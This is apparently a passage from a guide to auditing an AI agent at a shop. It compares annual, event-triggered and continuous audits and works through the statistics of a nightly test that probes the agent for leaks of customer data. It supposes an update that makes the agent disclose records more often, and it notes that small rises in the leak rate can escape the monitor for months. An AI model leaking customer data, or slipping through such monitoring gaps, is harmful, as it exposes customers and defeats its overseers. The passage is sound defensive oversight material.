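| Type of audit | When it finds the fault | Main strength | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
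| Annual, every February | After 11 months | Can question the scope, the hazards and who is responsible | Describes a system that may no longer exist |
| Triggered by events | Before the update goes live | Puts the effort where something has changed | Misses changes that nobody reports |
| Continuous | Within a day | Notices changes that nobody announced | Finds only what its tests look for |

If faults appear at random times, an annual audit leaves each one in place for six months on average. But it also gives people time to think, so they can notice that a mechanism was never built. A nightly automatic test of the identity check, for example, would not reveal that the shop has no automatic stop.

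Continuous testing also has statistical limits. Suppose a program sends 20 disclosure requests to a test copy every night, or 140 a week, and raises an alarm after two leaks in a week. If the supplier's update raises the leak rate from 0.2 to 2 per cent, the alarm has a 77 per cent chance of going off in the first week. At the old rate, there would be a false alarm in about 3 per cent of weeks, or once or twice a year. An alarm after a single leak would have a 94 per cent chance of catching the change in the first week, but there would be a false alarm in about one week in four, and staff would learn to ignore it. With either threshold, a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent could go unnoticed for months.

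Even a small operator can afford to combine all three types of audit. Every February, the shop pays an outsider to review the scope and hazard list and repeat a sample of the tests. The lead engineer and a colleague run the short test before each update. The nightly program covers the weeks in between, and on some nights it also switches off one mechanism in the test copy to reveal whether its backup has been lost. If the alarm goes off, the agent loses access to customer records until someone finds the cause.
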